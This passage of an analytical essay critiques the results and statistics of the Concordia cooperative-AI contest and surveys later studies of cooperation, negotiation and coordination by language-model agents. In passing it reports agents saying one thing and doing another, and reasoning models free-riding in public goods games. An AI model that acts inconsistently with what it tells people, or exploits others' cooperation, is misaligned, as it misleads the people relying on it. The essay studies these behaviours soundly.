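The rest of the ranking does not support the conclusion that modelling other people and avoiding risk work better than detecting clones. BIGAINLCo_synthetic_tom, whose designers credited its performance to reasoning about other characters' goals and beliefs, came tenth. Another agent with "loss aversion" in its name came 18th, 13 places below Yun's and just below the rational agent. If the name describes the design, loss aversion was the basic idea behind both a prizewinner and an agent that did no better than the baseline.

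The details of an agent's code may have mattered more than the idea behind it. Testing this would require removing one part of an agent at a time and rerunning the scenarios, and Smith and colleagues report no such experiment. They provided the submitted agents' code as a zip file, so others could try. Searches found only one team's code in public, in a repository called *Concordia Contest Neurips 2024*. It appears to belong to the agent that came 14th, which combined the negotiator Chris Voss's techniques with Elinor Ostrom's principles for managing shared resources. The repository describes what each component does but includes no test of how much each one contributed.

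An agent may also have behaved differently than its designer intended. Smith and colleagues had a language model compare each agent's code with its logs and found inconsistencies between intended and observed behaviour. Entrants also complained that agents said one thing and then did another.

The organisers also had a language model rate the agents from 1 to 5 on traits such as fairness and empathy, and agents with higher ratings tended to earn higher returns. But the model's assessments could be too favourable. It credited one merchant, Ivy Mossheart, with "strong interpersonal skills and cooperative intent" after she failed to make a deal.

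### Scores and skills

The average agent scored 0.426 on the rescaled range from 0 to 1. Averages varied widely between scenarios, exceeding 0.5 in several and approaching 0.9 in one. In some bargaining situations even two perfect cooperators would average only 0.5, so the overall figure does not mean that agents achieved 43% of the possible cooperation.

Smith and colleagues report a standard error of 0.005, which is far too small to account for the uncertainty from the choice of scenarios. If scenario averages typically differed from the overall mean by 0.2, a figure chosen for illustration, drawing a fresh set of 14 would shift the mean by about 0.2/√14, or 0.05, ten times the reported error.

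Before the contest, the organisers tagged each substrate with the skills they expected it to require. They then used a regression to estimate how each tag affected the scores. Persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Smith and colleagues conclude that agents struggled where a scenario required these skills. The tags overlap a good deal, however:

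| Substrate | Skill tags |
|---|---|
| Haggling | Negotiation, calculation |
| Pub Coordination | Coordination, persuasion, hidden information, social networks |
| Reality Show | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation, convention following |
| State Formation | Negotiation, persuasion |
| Labor Collective Action | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation |

The convention-following tag appears only in Reality Show, so low scores there could come from anything else about that substrate, including the minimum and maximum used for rescaling. The persuasion tag appears in every substrate except Haggling, so its estimated effect is largely a comparison between Haggling and the other four. Five substrates are too few to separate the effects of eight tags cleanly. The agents did score low, but there is only weak evidence that they did so because they lacked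 particular skills.

The same problem affects the skill profiles that Smith and colleagues inferred for individual agents. In these profiles, persuasion was the main skill that set the leading agents apart from the rational agent, and the lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour. For some agents, predictions from the tags, substrates and roles were less accurate than always guessing the agent's average score.

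### Fifteen above the baseline, five clearly better

The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that 15 submissions performed better than its highest baseline, the rational agent. Smith and colleagues report that only five did significantly better, and that most did about the same or significantly worse. Both can be true because the first count includes any lead, however small. The lowest of the 15 was rated three Elo points above the rational agent, which gives it an expected score of 50.4% against that agent.

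The second count comes from a regression that allows for some scenarios being harder than others. In outline, it assumes that

ln(s / (1 − s)) = scenario effect + agent effect

where s is the expected score and the rational agent's effect is set at zero. An agent effect of 0.2, for example, would raise a score of 0.43 to about 0.48. The regression gives a range of plausible values for each agent's effect, and "significantly better" presumably means that the whole range lies above zero.

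Some of the other ten may have been better than the rational agent, but by too little for the contest to detect. The results for the five also call for some caution, because all 25 comparisons use the rational agent's results. If it scored low by chance in those runs, every submission looks better than it should.

### What entrants reported

All 20 teams that answered the survey studied their agents' logs or replays, and 18 ran small experiments or simulations.

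Teams that tried alternative core ideas before settling on one had an average rank of 10.4, compared with 22.0 for teams that did not. But the second group must have been small. It had at most nine of the 26 teams, because the ten lowest places average only 21.5, and it may have had just one or two.

Even with larger groups, the gap would not show that trying alternatives improves an agent. Skilled programmers with plenty of time can try more ideas, and they would probably have built better agents anyway. Fourteen of the 20 teams felt they were short of computing power, which may have kept them from trying a second idea. The teams also seem to have answered when they could already know their results, which may have affected how they remembered their work.

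The survey's other correlations show how misleading a causal reading can be. Teams that rated themselves highly on open-source codebases tended to finish higher, with a correlation of −0.95 between skill and rank (a low rank number is good). The correlation for general programming was −0.81. Experience with language models correlated with a worse rank, at +0.48, but few people would conclude that entrants should have avoided it. The −0.95 figure is also surprisingly strong for self-reported skill, and Smith and colleagues don't state how many answers it is based on.

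Similarly, teams that spent between 11% and 50% of their time debugging did better than those that spent at most 10% or more than 75%. Too much debugging may waste time, but teams with badly broken agents also have to debug more.

### Limits of the contest

Several participants told the organisers that their agents had scored markedly higher in the development phase than in the evaluation. Smith and colleagues suggest that entrants may have overfitted their agents to the published scenarios. The daily automatic score and public leaderboard encouraged such overfitting.

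Other explanations are possible. The background agents in the development phase were all inclined to cooperate, whereas some in the evaluation gave no opportunity to cooperate. The evaluation model also changed partway through the contest, which may have contributed.

All the agents ran on the same model, Gemma 2 9B, which made the contest fairer but limits how far its conclusions apply. The model sometimes failed to produce meaningful output, so a good design could score poorly. A scaffold that does arithmetic might also help a small model but add nothing to one that can do the arithmetic itself. The ranking therefore reflects how well each scaffold worked with Gemma 2 9B, and the order might change with another model.

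Later work gives good reason to take that possibility seriously. Entrants had to decide how much of an agent's past to put in its prompt. *The Memory Curse* (2026) tested models with histories of different lengths in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Without a reasoning step, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time with a history length of 1 but only 25% with a length of 80. Google's Gemma 3 12B cooperated almost every time at both lengths. A memory component that works well with one model may therefore sharply reduce cooperation in another.

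The company that trained a model also matters. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports cooperation rates of 69% to 71.5% for four leading Anthropic models and 1.5% to 6.3% for OpenAI's two newest small models. The provider explained more of the variation than a model's size, generation or ability to reason. Models that cooperated more did not demand less in bargaining, so the contest may have combined separate traits by averaging scores across haggling, strikes and other scenarios.

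### Stronger models and later contests

Searches found no rerun of the contest's scenarios with a stronger model, so it is unknown how today's agents would score on them. Other tests of recent models suggest that only some of the old weaknesses have faded.

Agents seem to do much better at negotiation. In the simulated supply chains of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), they reached a deal 98.9% of the time and realised 95.4% of the available gains before the cost of delay. They took about three rounds, while an ideal bargainer would have needed 1.25, and they kept only 66.2% of the gains once the cost of delay was included. More capable models realised more of the gains.

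Coordinating with strangers remains hard, even in very simple games. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which. She can give up points to show him the animal, which leaves the pair with a sure 5 points, or signal with a light without giving up any. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Since they have never agreed what the light means, guessing after a signal earns ½ × 10 − ½ × 10 = 0 points on average, so Alice should show him the animal.

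Many leading models signalled anyway. In one game Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean "cat", while GPT-5.2 took "dog" to be the natural reading. The much smaller Qwen3-14B found the safe solution. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 showed the animal more often with more reasoning, but GPT-5.6 Sol showed it far less often than GPT-5.2 did. Concordia's characters can usually talk beforehand, but these players could not, so this is a purer and in some ways harsher test.

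Greater capability doesn't make a model more willing to cooperate either. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games, in which everyone benefits from a common pot whether or not they pay into it. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models on four social dilemmas, and all of them consistently defected when they played just once. That is hard to reconcile with the 70% cooperation of Anthropic's models in the other study. Different instructions may explain it, since the models in *CoopEval* could have selfish goals.

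Since defecting is the rational choice in such one-off games, Tewolde and colleagues changed the rules. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and the victim 0. If the players sign a contract that makes a lone defector give the victim 2 points, defecting earns 1 point and cooperating earns 2, whatever the other player does. The most effective of the four arrangements they tried were contracts and mediators to whom players could delegate their decisions. Repeated play helped much less when the partners kept changing. The Concordia entrants could change only their agents, not the rules.

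The closest successor to the contest is MindGames, held at NeurIPS in 2025, where 76 teams submitted 944 agents for four games. *The MindGames Challenge* lists cooperative intelligence as an aim, but the scoring fits that aim poorly. In the three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, a player must have or share the highest total to win, so two players who gain by cooperating still lose if the third ends with a higher total.

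The results are more useful as evidence about scaffolding. *MINDGAMES* (2026) reports that one team's win rate fell from 25% to 16.7% after it gave its agent extra memory and a deduction step. The same design won 45% of its games once the team had trained the model on examples from a stronger one. Concordia entrants could not train Gemma 2, so the added scaffolding may also have hurt some of their more elaborate agents. Scaffolding can still help, since another MindGames team did 4.7 times better after splitting its agent into one part that assessed the situation and one that chose the action. This split resembles the one in fluffyagent.

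Training could also make up for a model's small size. The team In2AI trained an eight-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning and won the open division for general play, ahead of agents that used only prompting with GPT-5. In2AI and In2AI Megamind may not be the same people, despite the similar names.

Plain instructions can still make a big difference to much stronger models. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared groups in which each user had a separate agent with a single agent serving everybody. When researchers' agents shared a computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, while the single agent achieved 64%.

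In a simulated clinic, the same model's teams booked the urgent patient in time and found a new slot for the displaced one in 70.5% of cases. Paliskara and colleagues then told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. Success rose to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. These instructions were specific to the clinic, and other settings needed different fixes. The Concordia entrants had to write their instructions before knowing which scenarios their agents would face.
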